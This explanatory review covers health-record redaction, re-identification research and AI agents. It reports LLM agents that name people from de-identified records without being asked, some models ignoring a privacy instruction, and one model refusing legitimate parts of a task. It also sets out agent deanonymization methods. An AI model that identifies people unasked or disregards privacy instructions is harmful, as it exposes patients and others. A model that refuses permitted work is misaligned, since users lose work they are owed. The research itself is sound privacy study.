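| Young and Matthews | No | No | Yes; no effect detected |

None of these studies measures how a model's guesses about redacted text affect an agent's actions, so they can't show how often a wrong guess would lead an agent to prescribe the wrong drug.

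### When reconstruction is ordinary inference

Infilling mostly fails without the right background documents. GLM restored fewer than 1% of the masks in court judgments at Level 1. Redaction therefore works well when the filter has removed names or case numbers and an outsider has only a single redacted document. It offers less protection against an agent that can search a hospital's records, because everything the agent can access is background knowledge. It also offers less protection for diagnoses, since a model needs only general medical knowledge to connect buprenorphine with opioid addiction.

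An agent needs to infer some missing details to be useful, just as a doctor who sees insulin on a medication list infers that the patient probably has diabetes. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025) uses this kind of inference to fill gaps in health records. A language model helps list chart entries that can stand in for a missing value, such as an infection diagnosis when a blood test for inflammation is missing.

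Even this approved kind of inference produces plausible errors. The model's list appeared to recover 38 missing values for the inflammation test, while chart reviewers recovered only 10. Some of the disagreement came from diagnoses such as urinary tract infections, which matched the word "infection" but seemed irrelevant to the reviewers. A version of the list with clinicians' input recovered 28.

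Whether an inference is acceptable depends partly on why the information is missing. If a filter removed "diabetes" from a patient's chart by mistake, an agent that infers it from a mention of insulin is restoring a detail that belongs there. If the hospital meant to hide the diagnosis, the same inference breaches the patient's privacy. The agent can't tell from a plain [REDACTED] marker which of these happened.

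Labelling a guess in Keller's plan, as in "possible opioid addiction, inferred from counselling appointments", lets the doctor check it, but everyone else who reads the plan would see it too. The agent could ask the doctor instead of writing the guess down.

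## Studies that identify people in de-identified records

Naming the person in a de-identified record, unlike inferring a hidden diagnosis, usually requires linkage, which means matching details in the record to a second source that contains both those details and a name. For decades, this mostly meant comparing tables. In 2026, several research teams showed that AI agents with web search can link records using ordinary text.

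### How linkage works

Suppose a hospital releases these invented records after removing the names:

| Record | Born | Sex | ZIP code | Treated for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 May 1958 | F | 45402 | Heroin addiction |
| 2 | 2 September 1958 | F | 45402 | Asthma |
| 3 | 30 November 1958 | F | 45410 | Broken wrist |
| 4 | 14 May 1958 | M | 45402 | Diabetes |

A public voter list includes Ruth Keller, female, born on 14 May 1958, in ZIP code 45402. Only record 1 matches her, so anyone with both files can link Keller to the heroin addiction. If the hospital shortens birth dates to the year and ZIP codes to the first three digits, the first three records all match her.

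Even if Keller is the only registered voter who fits record 1, the record could belong to another woman with the same birth date and ZIP code who isn't registered to vote.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used this method on insurance data covering 135,000 patients in Massachusetts. She bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and used it to find the medical record of William Weld, the state's governor. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code was probably unique for 87% of Americans. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the ZIP code estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%.

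The Cambridge list shows why birth date, sex and ZIP code together can identify so many people. A century of birth dates, two sexes and five ZIP codes make 365,000 combinations, and the city had only 54,805 voters. If voters were spread evenly across the combinations, each would have about an 86% chance of being the only one with theirs. Birth year, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code make only 200 combinations, with an average of 274 voters in each.

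Finding the name behind a unique record also takes a second source that lists the person. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes a later test by Sweeney's team on volunteers in a DNA project who had put their DNA data online. Of 1,130 volunteers, 579 had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code, and the team named 241 (42%) of them. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames as correct.

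### The Netflix ratings

Removing birth dates and ZIP codes doesn't make a record anonymous if the rest of it is distinctive. Netflix once published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a data-mining contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that someone who knew two to eight of a subscriber's ratings could often find that person's whole record, even if the dates they had for the ratings were off by two weeks and some of the ratings were completely wrong.

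This works because most people's viewing histories are unique. Thousands of subscribers may have rated a popular film, but few have rated the same handful of films at about the same times. No fixed list of quasi-identifiers can prevent this, since any rating an attacker knows becomes a clue. Ford and colleagues describe a similar problem in patient records, where dated events can form a sequence that no other patient shares. They also note that a single detail could reveal a person, such as living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift.

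Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the Netflix data with public reviews on the film site IMDb and identified the records of a small number of real users. A later review appears to list this test, with two people identified out of 50 and no verification.

### What the systematic review found

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) looked for every published attack that had actually identified people. It found 14, six of them on health data. The average success rate was 26% overall and 34% for health data, but the studies were few and many were small, so the true average for health data could have been anywhere from 0% to 74%.

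Only two of the 14 attacks used data de-identified to a recognised standard, and only one of those used health data. In that test, which HHS commissioned, researchers correctly identified two of 15,000 patients (0.013%) whose records met the Safe Harbor rules. At the other extreme, an expert witness in a court case identified 18 of 20 people from a cancer registry using only cancer type, ZIP code and date of diagnosis.

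El Emam and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to show whether de-identification works. They advised organisations to keep using the standards, backed by contracts that forbid re-identification. A 2015 correction disclosed that El Emam had founded a company, Privacy Analytics. The 0.013% figure comes from a test in 2010, long before anyone could use an AI agent to re-identify records.

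### Agents that match interviews to scientists

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI. In 125 of them, the AI asked a scientist to describe a recent research project. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to match these descriptions to published papers.

A language model first picked out 24 interviews that discussed published work. An agent with web search then looked for each paper and rated its confidence, which was "very high" for seven matches. Li checked these by hand and accepted six, rejecting one because the project was probably still unpublished. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the papers were dissertations, which identify the scientist because they have only one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the choice.

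Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The attack therefore tested light redaction rather than a recognised de-identification standard.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It claimed to identify 11 and gave no name for the other 22. For two of the 11, the transcript conflicted with the academic profile the agent had found, so the researchers counted nine successes and a precision of 82%. They acknowledge that they can't fully verify the nine. If two more were wrong, precision would be 64%.

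### Linking online accounts

Lermen and colleagues got firmer numbers from 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles, then asked an agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly. The filter was light and left in employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues.

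They also built a faster system for searching large collections. One language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, and a search program finds the most similar accounts. Other models then choose the best match and decide whether to accept it. Recall here is the share of people the system matches correctly.

Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the system matched 54.2% of people at 90% precision and 45.1% at 99% precision. (A separate analysis in the same paper gives 33.0% instead of 45.1%.) An adaptation of the Netflix method matched 0.1%. The system also matched the older and newer halves of the same person's Reddit comments for about a third of users at 99% precision.

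The method performed much worse when it had less information. On Reddit film discussions, where it could use only people's opinions of films, recall was 8.5% at 90% precision. Recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

### Identifying people without being asked

The agents in these experiments had instructions to find people, but a hospital's agent might identify someone by accident while doing ordinary work. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* with pairs of ten-record tables about invented people. In each pair, one table was anonymous, the other identified its subjects, and exactly one person appeared in both.

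In one scenario, the user asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. In another, the user names a customer and asks the agent to find them in the anonymous table. The researchers repeated the tests with a privacy instruction that told agents not to link the tables through shared details and to offer group-level statistics instead.

The table shows average results across 60 cases before and after adding the instruction. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures whether the agent completed its assignment.

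| Request | Model | Linked the person | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find a named person | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| Find a named person | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Find a named person | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

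Agents linked de-identified records to people without being asked, and the instruction prevented most of this. It lowered the task score by 0.05–0.10 for ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5's score fell far more when the user named a target, because the model also refused legitimate parts of the work.

The 77% probably overstates how often this would happen in practice. Ko and colleagues designed every task to require both tables, which encourages an agent to compare them row by row, and they counted a success if the agent made the match at any point in the conversation. However, the privacy instruction could impair an agent's work more than the results suggest. Only one person appears in both tables, so linking them can't show whether reviews predict spending, and an agent loses little by not linking them. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the answer. The instruction could do much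 more harm when an agent has to combine a patient's pharmacy and hospital records.

Ko and colleagues also reran the Netflix attack on a pool of 1,000 subscribers. Given two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0–60.2% for the original method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. The main change is that a user can now describe the task in plain English instead of writing a program.

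### How current anonymizers fare

Li returned to the problem in October 2026 with *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026). The researchers wanted interviews for which they knew the right answers, so they started with 822 real people who had identified themselves on Reddit to answer questions from the public. A language model used facts from web pages about each person to write an invented interview about AI at work, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers.

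The five best agents identified 47–48% of the people. Three models that anyone can download identified 15–28% from memory, without web search, so cutting off an agent's internet access wouldn't remove the risk.

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews for which at least one agent had already found the right person. The table shows how often agents still succeeded. The average covers twelve combinations of model and settings.

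| Defence | Text changed | Average | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Masking, then rewording the interview | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% | 46.2% |
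| Telling the agent not to identify anyone | – | 21.6% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

The masking tool was Microsoft's Presidio, which many organisations use. It did little to prevent identification because people can often be identified from ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time. Wen and Li report that 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one agent after masking. Kimi K3 alone also identified 85.3%, so if both figures are right, the other agents identified no one that Kimi K3 missed.

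False details protected people better, partly because the model that inserted them had a list of the true facts to look for. But several agents noticed the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

The privacy instruction had the lowest average success rate, but some models ignored it. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate rose from 42.7% to 47.6%. Models that obeyed often withheld only the name. Of the responses that named nobody, 37% came after the person's name had appeared in the agent's search results, and 58% still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a reader to find them. An instruction like this could stop a hospital's own agent from naming patients by accident, but an attacker would leave it out.

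### Why the success rates are hard to compare

The studies differ in whom they tested and in what they accepted as a correct match:

| Test | Subjects | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who discussed published work | A paper that fit the interview when Li checked by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues, interviews | 33 scientists who discussed past research | A name that passed a manual check against the transcript |
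| Lermen and colleagues, agent on Hacker News | 338 users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages | The person on the linked page |
| Ko and colleagues, web searches | 40 AOL search histories with recurring places, jobs or interests | A name that public evidence supported |
| Wen and Li, real interviews | All 1,250 people Anthropic interviewed | The same name in at least three of four runs |
| Wen and Li, invented interviews | 822 people who had identified themselves online | The right name anywhere among the agent's suggestions |

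The identification rate can change several-fold depending only on which people are included. Li's six matches are 25% of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, but 4.8% of all 125 scientists. The nine matches by Lermen and colleagues are 27% of 33, or 7.2% of 125. When Wen and Li tried all 1,250 interviews, they found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Ko and colleagues identified ten people from 40 AOL search histories, which they chose from a much larger set because the searches contained many clues.

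None of the four teams that worked on Anthropic's interviews had a list of the real names. A manual check can reject a poor match, but it can't rule out a colleague with a very similar project. Requiring the same name in three of four runs filters out random guesses, though an agent can make the same mistake three times.

The invented interviews have a definite answer, but the scoring is lenient, because an agent that suggests several people gets full credit if one of them is right. For the six strongest agents, only 18–45% of the suggested names were correct, but this rose to 89–97% for names the agents marked as high-confidence. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong names, without knowing the right answers, by keeping only the high-confidence ones. A less careful user might attach the wrong name to someone's medical history.

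### Why these rates do not apply to hospital patients

The people in these tests had public information online that matched the text. Scientists publish papers about their projects, and the Hacker News users had posted links to their own CVs. The invented interviews were built from web pages that the agents could find. Most patients have no web page about their hospital stay. If nothing public mentions Keller's detox or broken hip, an agent can't link the chart to Keller by searching for those events.

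The risk varies widely even among people with a public profile. In the AgentDoxx tests, agents confidently and correctly identified professors 51% of the time on average, but actors 6% of the time. A professor's employer and research topic may fit only one person, while an actor shares film credits with a large cast. Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the general population.

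Results also depend on how many people have a match to find. In most of the tests by Lermen and colleagues, everyone had one. The researchers calculate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find 9% of those people at 90% precision. That would require a false alarm rate of about one in a million, but they tested only about 5,000 people without a match. Zero false alarms in 5,000 is consistent with a rate as high as 0.06%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the system's matches would be right.

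Ford and colleagues found no reports of anyone re-identifying a patient from MIMIC-III, a widely shared US database of intensive care records, or from UK health data shared for research. This is weak evidence of safety, since someone who secretly identified a patient would have little reason to announce it. The researchers rate the risk from clinical text as very low, but only when the text stays in a secure research environment that vets its users and keeps outside data out, whereas an agent with web search has access to outside data. They also explain that the risk can be calculated for tables but not for free text, because nobody knows in advance which details a note will contain.

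An attacker could also use information that isn't on public web pages. Keller's neighbours may know about the detox, and an employer would know the dates of any sick leave. The doctor treating Keller already knows whose chart it is, so the concern is others who might see the text, such as staff at the company that runs the model or anyone who can read its stored logs. None of these studies tested what such people could do with a filtered chart.

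### What removing more details costs

Removing more quasi-identifiers lowers the risk of linkage, and the first removals can lose little useful information. Keller's exact birthday and ZIP code could help someone with a voter list identify Keller, but they add almost nothing to a medication plan beyond what an age provides.

In the AgentDoxx tests, larger reductions in identification required removing disproportionately more text. Masking 0.42% of the text lowered the average identification rate by 13 points. Lowering it by 40 points through deletion required removing 2.64%, about six times as much text for about three times the reduction. Wen and Li didn't measure how useful the interviews were afterwards, but they warn that removing a short, distinctive passage can discard information a reader needs. Replacing true details with false ones gave about the same protection and changed much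 less text, but an agent might act on the false details.

The clinical details in a medical chart are often the most distinctive. Few 67-year-olds break a hip three weeks after leaving a heroin detox programme, so someone who knows Keller might recognise the chart even with every name, place and calendar date removed. The agent needs those same details to choose a safe opioid dose.

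## Field studies of redacted health records, and one fatal case

Field evidence on redaction comes from doctors, nurses and researchers who worked with health records after someone had removed part of them. Their experience shows how real redaction affects medical knowledge and decisions about patients. The results don't transfer directly to AI agents, because people and agents may notice different gaps.

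### Addiction claims that vanished from research data

In late 2013, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency responsible for public health insurance, began removing records of addiction from the data it gives researchers. Medicare mainly covers older and disabled people, and Medicaid covers people on low incomes. *In NEJM*, by Bagley and Frakt, describes the removal as an unannounced break with long-standing practice. CMS wanted to comply with 42 CFR Part 2, a federal rule from the 1970s that protects addiction treatment records. *Medicare Substance Abuse Data Redacted for 4 Years, Fueling Flawed Research* (Murtha, 2018) attributes the change to a new interpretation of the rule.

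CMS removed whole claims instead of single words. A claim is the bill for a hospital stay or an appointment, and it lists the patient's diagnoses and procedures. If any code on a claim concerned substance use, CMS withheld all of it, including the other diagnoses and the cost of the stay.

Bagley and Frakt estimated that redaction removed about 4.5% of inpatient claims in Medicare and 8% in Medicaid. In newer data, the Medicare figure was 6.43% for 2013 and 6.8% for 2014.

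Kathryn Rough and colleagues measured the effect on Medicaid data in a 2016 research letter in the medical journal JAMA. They compared 2000–2006, for which they had complete data, with 2007–2010, for which CMS had removed the addiction claims. Bagley cites their HIV figures in *If you care about research, you should care about federal data suppression*. About 2,076 of every 100,000 Medicaid beneficiaries had a recorded HIV diagnosis in 2006, compared with only 1,254 in 2007.

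The table shows the changes in hospital diagnoses from the same research, as listed in The Hospitalist's *Privacy measure inadvertently suppresses substance abuse data*.

| Condition | Often occurs with substance use? | Change in inpatient diagnosis rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Yes | −57% |
| Tobacco use | Yes | −51% |
| Cirrhosis | Yes | −49% |
| Depression | Yes | −38% |
| Anxiety | Yes | −27% |
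| HIV | Yes | −24% |
| Type 2 diabetes, stroke, hypertension, kidney disease | No | No appreciable change |

The 24% for HIV is smaller than the 40% drop between Bagley's two figures. The likely reason is that Bagley compares two single years, while the 24% takes account of the trend over the whole period. (The Hospitalist dates the policy itself to 2007. CMS apparently removed claims from older years of data when it released new files from 2013 onwards.)

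The four conditions in the last row are the controls. A change in hospital coding or incomplete files from some states could also reduce recorded diagnoses, but most such causes would have reduced diabetes and stroke diagnoses too. Only diagnoses of conditions common among people who use drugs, alcohol or tobacco fell, which suggests that the redaction caused the drop. A real change in the health of drug users could have produced the same pattern only if it had more than halved hospital diagnoses of hepatitis C almost overnight.

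The removal also eliminated half of the hospital tobacco diagnoses, presumably because they were on the same claims as diagnoses involving alcohol or other drugs. Tobacco was not the target, since the current text of the rule, in eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2025), excludes it from the definition of a substance use disorder.

Outpatient data was affected much less, and the only statistically significant change was a 6.3% fall in recorded anxiety. The Incidental Economist's *How much Medicare data are being withheld anyway?* estimates that CMS withheld about 5% of Medicare's inpatient claims, but only 1% of claims from outpatient facilities and 0.5% of claims from doctors, which helps explain the difference. Research using the same files could therefore be nearly right about clinic visits but badly wrong about hospital stays.

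Because the data were missing not at random, comparisons between groups could also be wrong. Rough and colleagues warned that some hospitals might look better than they were. Suppose two hospitals each discharge 1,000 patients, and 150 patients at each are readmitted within a month. The first hospital treats many people with addictions, and 60 of its readmission claims include an addiction code, compared with 10 at the second. If CMS removes those claims but keeps the claims for the original stays, the readmission rate will appear to be 9% at the first hospital and 14% at the second, although the true rate at both is 15%. An insurer that rewards low readmission rates would then pay the first hospital more by mistake.

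### How far the Medicare totals were off

In *Long-Term Implications Of A Short-Term Policy*, Austin, Bynum and colleagues (2018) studied the same policy in Medicare. Murtha reports that 7.1% of 6.3 million beneficiaries had at least one claim redacted. Estimates from the redacted data understated the prevalence of hepatitis C by 11.7%, with a larger error for people under 65. They also understated inpatient spending by $6.8 billion, or about 5%.

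An error of 11.7% is much smaller than the 57% fall in Medicaid's hospital diagnoses, but the two figures measure different things. A prevalence estimate usually counts a person as having hepatitis C if any claim mentions it, so a patient whose hospital claim was removed may still have the diagnosis on a clinic bill. Medicare's patients are also older on average, and probably fewer of them have an addiction on record.

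The errors were larger among patients with more information to redact. Roberto, Brandt and colleagues (2017) compared the claims of Medicare patients with serious mental illness against the total spending on each patient, which CMS had not redacted. For 19.7% of patients, the claims didn't add up to the total. Among patients with redacted claims, the remaining claims understated spending under Part A, which pays for hospital care, by 57.0%.

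CMS had removed the addiction claims to protect patients' privacy, but anyone with both sets of figures could make this comparison, find the patients whose claims fell short of the total, and infer that most or all of them had a claim related to substance use. Roberto and colleagues used the shortfall to pick out the affected patients for their study. The data had no names, so the shortfall alone wouldn't reveal who they were.

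Ellen Meara, one of the researchers on the study by Austin and colleagues, told Murtha that the biggest problem was the research that never took place. The redaction coincided with the opioid epidemic and a major expansion of health insurance, when officials most needed to know which policies were working. But Meara couldn't name a hospital or health system that the bad data had harmed. None of these studies set out to measure how many privacy breaches the redaction prevented.

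CMS dropped the policy in mid-2017 and began restoring the missing claims. Murtha notes that data sets from private insurers still contained redactions, and that researchers typically didn't know what the insurers had removed.

### A clinic that let patients hide their records

*Provider Responses to Patients Controlling Access to their Electronic Health Records* (Tierney, Alpert and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of redaction during ordinary care at a primary care clinic in Indianapolis. There, 105 patients chose which staff could see their electronic records. They could hide everything or only sensitive categories, such as mental health, HIV, and drug or alcohol use. Eight of the clinic's nine doctors and all 23 other staff took part, and the researchers followed them for six months.

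Leventhal, Cummins and colleagues describe the filter in *Designing a System for Patients Controlling Providers' Access*. It removed data silently, because a notice could have let a doctor guess what was missing. For the same reason, it hid negative results of sensitive tests as well as positive ones. Staff knew that some patients might have restrictions, but not which patients.

Every patient's screen had a button for "breaking the glass", an override that let staff see hidden information when care required it. Pressing it revealed the full record for that session. The system logged who pressed it, when, and which screen they viewed next.

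To hide an HIV diagnosis, the filter also had to remove anything that implied it, including antiretroviral drugs, certain infections and every note from the HIV clinic. The filter kept drugs with common uses outside the sensitive categories, such as some antidepressants that also treat nerve pain.

The filter did not redact free-text notes unless they came from a restricted clinic or specialty, because removing individual mentions of sensitive information would have taken too much work. In a demonstration, a fictitious patient hides all mental health data, and a doctor searches the record for the anti-anxiety drug alprazolam. The filter hides the pharmacy entries, but the drug still appears in two discharge summaries and a visit note. The researchers didn't tell patients about this limit, because they thought the explanation would be hard to follow. Some patients therefore probably believed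 they had hidden facts that staff could still read.

In *Patient Preferences in Controlling Access to Their Electronic Health Records*, Schwartz, Caine and colleagues found that 60 of the 105 patients gave all staff full access. Of the 45 who restricted someone's access, 36 hid the entire record from that person, and nine hid particular topics or periods of their lives. Five patients hid everything from everyone.

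The system offered fine control, but most of the patients who used it chose all or nothing, perhaps because hiding the whole record took a single tick. Schwartz and colleagues also wonder whether some patients blocked access when they meant to grant it. A patient who hid the whole record to conceal a drug problem would also have hidden allergies and current prescriptions.

### What breaking the glass showed

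During the study, 92 of the 105 patients returned to the clinic. Staff used the "break the glass" override for six of the 43 patients with hidden data (14%) and for none of the 49 without any. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.01), so staff may sometimes have sensed that a record was incomplete.

Staff can't have been very good at telling which records were redacted, though. Of the 102 times they pressed the button, 92 were for patients outside the study, whose records had no redactions. The clinic presumably had far more patients outside the study than in it, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean a high rate.

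Staff never used the break-the-glass override for the other 37 patients with hidden data. They may not have needed the information, or they may not have known it was missing. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be reassuring. Staff also opened the records at fewer than half of the study patients' visits, so the redaction often could not have had any effect.

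In a staff survey after the trial, 71% thought quality of care would suffer if patients could restrict access to their records, and 58% thought it could harm their relationships with patients, but 54% agreed that patients should control who sees their records. Only 24 people responded, so each answer accounts for about four percentage points (Ivanova, Tang and colleagues, 2022, *Behavioral Health Professionals’ Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 2)*).

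The 71% figure reflects opinion about what would happen. Tierney and colleagues recorded overrides and attitudes, but not whether any patient received the wrong treatment because of hidden data. A trial this small would probably not have detected such harm. If redaction caused a serious error for one patient in 100, a group of 43 would have a 65% chance of containing no errors.

### Whether professionals notice a silent redaction

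Ivanova and colleagues tested this more directly. They held four focus groups with 28 behavioral health staff, including counsellors, nurses, case managers and a few doctors. Each group saw a real patient's record without the items the patient had chosen to withhold. The researchers didn't reveal at first that they had removed anything.

In 26 of 32 relevant remarks (81%), participants recognised that information was missing. In three they showed no awareness that anything was missing, and in three they were unsure whether the record was complete. Some participants explained that they were used to working with incomplete records. This attitude is reasonable in a clinic, but it also makes a redacted record look like any other to them.

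The 81% is a share of remarks, not of people, and it probably overstates how often staff would notice a gap in practice. The groups had just learned, with an example, how patients can hide parts of a record. Members of each group were also talking to each other, so one person who spotted a gap could alert the rest.

A mismatch in a record can reveal that information is missing. One participant saw a diagnosis of schizophrenia with no antipsychotic drug on the medication list, and would have asked the patient about it. But the hidden items apparently included a past suicide attempt, and a record can look complete without mentioning one. One participant doubted that a therapist's assessment would include questions about everything that was missing.

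When the researchers revealed the hidden items, about two-thirds of participants' remarks concerned the need to know them. The most common plan was to ask the patient and explain why the answer mattered. That could work when a patient left something out because it seemed irrelevant, but it is less likely to work when the patient hid it out of fear or shame, which participants thought was the most common reason for withholding information.

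### What patients hold back themselves

Clinicians who can see the whole record may still lack important facts, because patients who don't trust the record may keep things out of it. Patel, Beckjord and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy*, analysed a national survey of 3,959 US adults from 2011–2012. About 12% said they had at some point kept information from a health care provider because of concerns about the privacy or security of their medical record.

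The survey doesn't show what people withheld or whether it mattered, and "ever" could mean any time in their lives. Only 36.7% of those invited responded. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but the true figure may be higher, because people who distrust institutions with their data may also be less willing to fill in a government survey.

People who rated their care highly were less likely to have withheld information. Good care may build trust, or people who trust their doctors may give them better ratings. People who thought their provider used computerised records were no more likely to withhold information than others.

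The invented prescribing example from earlier can show how much harm such silence might do. Of 1,000 surgical patients, 50 have a history of opioid addiction. Suppose the hospital filters nothing, but 12% of those 50 never mention their history to anyone. Six patients would then receive an opioid that is dangerous for them, and the expected loss per patient would rise from 0.1 to about 0.69. A careful prescriber couldn't avoid this, because only about 0.6% of patients with no recorded history would have one, well below the 2% at which the opioid stops being the better choice. The 12% comes from the general population, though, and people with an addiction may have stronger reasons to stay silent.

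Kenneth Certa, a psychiatrist, told Psychiatric News that officials wrote Part 2 to encourage heroin users to enter methadone treatment by assuring them that their records would stay confidential and out of the hands of law enforcement. The rule's stated aim is to keep patients' treatment records from making them more vulnerable than people who don't seek treatment. If the rule works, some of the facts it hides from other doctors would never have been recorded without it.

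### Jessica Grubb's chart

Jessica Grubb, a 30-year-old from Michigan, was recovering from heroin addiction when a running injury led to an infection that needed surgery. Grubb and her family told hospital staff about the addiction and said she should not be given opioids. According to Pharmacy Times' *Federal Statute Known as Jessie's Law Takes Effect* (2020), her chart recorded the history eight times. The doctor who discharged her never received this information and prescribed oxycodone, a strong opioid. Grubb died of an overdose soon after going home, in March 2016.

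In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter to the health secretary, Joe Manchin and Shelley Moore Capito wrote that the discharging doctor "missed this note in her medical record". In both accounts, the history was in the hospital's own chart, but neither shows where in the chart the eight entries were or which parts the doctor opened.

### Whether the confidentiality rule was to blame

Campaigners for a change in the law blamed Part 2. In 2019, Psychiatric News called it "one of the culprits" in Grubb's death. The article was advocacy as well as reporting, since it included an appeal for readers to urge their representatives to support a bill named after Grubb that would loosen the rule.

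The campaigners argued that Part 2 often keeps records of addiction treatment separate from the rest of a patient's records, so other doctors can't see them. Certa said that people in the field called it "the click law", because a provider asked about a patient's addiction treatment would refuse even to confirm having treated the patient, and hang up. Elie Aoun, another psychiatrist, described how a clinic might prescribe a sedative for anxiety without knowing that the patient took opioids, a combination that can kill. Aoun also pointed out that doctors need these records even when a patient is open about an addiction, because they show which drugs the patient has already tried and what led to past relapses.

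These dangers are plausible, but they don't match what happened to Grubb. She and her family had told the hospital staff about her addiction, so the hospital didn't need a treatment programme's records to learn about it. Part 2 covers information created by programmes that offer addiction treatment. For example, under the current text, the rule doesn't normally apply to emergency staff who send a patient to intensive care after an apparent overdose, because treating addiction isn't their main job. It also expressly allows other doctors to write about a patient's addiction in their own notes without bringing those notes under the rule.

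HHS has amended these provisions since 2016, so they may differ from the law in force when Grubb died. Either way, the rule didn't prevent the hospital from recording the history in the chart eight times.

Part 2 may have contributed indirectly. Grubb had been through rehabilitation four times, and records from those programmes might have made the warning harder to overlook. Uncertainty about the rule may also have discouraged hospitals from displaying a patient's addiction prominently. Manchin and Capito acknowledged past concern about how display guidelines should deal with Part 2. No source shows that either factor affected Grubb's care.

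Poor display is the better explanation. Pharmacy Times observes that a chart can hold so much information that important things get overlooked, and gives Grubb as an example. For drug allergies, hospitals already had software that interrupts with an alert when a doctor prescribes, for example, an antibiotic to which the patient is allergic. Grubb's history was in the chart, but apparently nothing brought it to the doctor's attention during prescribing.

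Redaction therefore didn't cause Grubb's death, but it can lead to the same final step, in which someone writes a prescription without a fact that others know. The case also shows that a decision can be unsafe even when the relevant fact is in the record. An agent that read Grubb's whole chart would have had eight chances to find the history, but it would have had none behind a filter like the one in Ruth Keller's case.

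### Two laws in Grubb's name

Congress responded to both explanations. Jessie's Law, which addresses display, passed in October 2018 as part of a larger act on opioids. It requires HHS to develop and distribute standards for displaying a patient's history of opioid addiction in the chart when the patient has provided it.

The law was meant to lead to an alert that would warn doctors before they prescribed an opioid to such a patient, as for an allergy. Pharmacy Times described that alert in 2020 as the law's result, but the law, as the senators describe it, gave the task to HHS and didn't itself change any hospital's software. In April 2024, more than five years after the law passed, Manchin and Capito complained that HHS still hadn't released best practices for including the history in electronic records.

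The Protecting Jessica Grubb's Legacy Act became law in 2020 as part of a pandemic relief package. It brought Part 2's confidentiality rules closer to HIPAA. HHS implemented it through a final rule in February 2024, and organisations had until February 2026 to comply. Of the two laws, HHS fully implemented only this one, although it fits Grubb's case less well.

Under the current rule, a patient can give a single consent for all treatment, payment and health care operations. A hospital that receives records under that consent doesn't have to keep them separate from the rest of the chart. This removes a common reason for separating addiction records, but the patient still has to consent, and programmes aren't required to share records even with consent.

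The rule still restricts what a programme can reveal about a gap. Without consent or another exception, a programme must not answer a question about a patient in a way that reveals addiction treatment. It may hand over a copy of the regulations, but it may not confirm that they restrict disclosure of that patient's records. A marker such as "addiction record withheld" on one person's chart would reveal what the programme has to protect. Similarly, according to the eCFR, clinics that treat only addiction need written consent even to acknowledge that a patient is there.

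An addiction programme has more freedom to share information with its own AI agent. It can give a contractor the information needed to provide services such as data processing, as long as the contractor agrees in writing to follow Part 2. This would probably cover a company that runs an agent for the programme, so Part 2 doesn't necessarily require a filter between the programme's records and its agent.

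Suppose the detox programme that treated Keller falls under Part 2. If Keller has given the single consent, the programme can send its records to the hospital, and the hospital can store them with its other records. If Keller has refused, the hospital will usually receive nothing from the programme. But if Keller mentions the detox to the surgeon, the surgeon can write it in the chart, and Part 2 doesn't restrict that note. So a hospital that strips "heroin detox" from its own notes before its agent reads them goes further than Part 2 requires.

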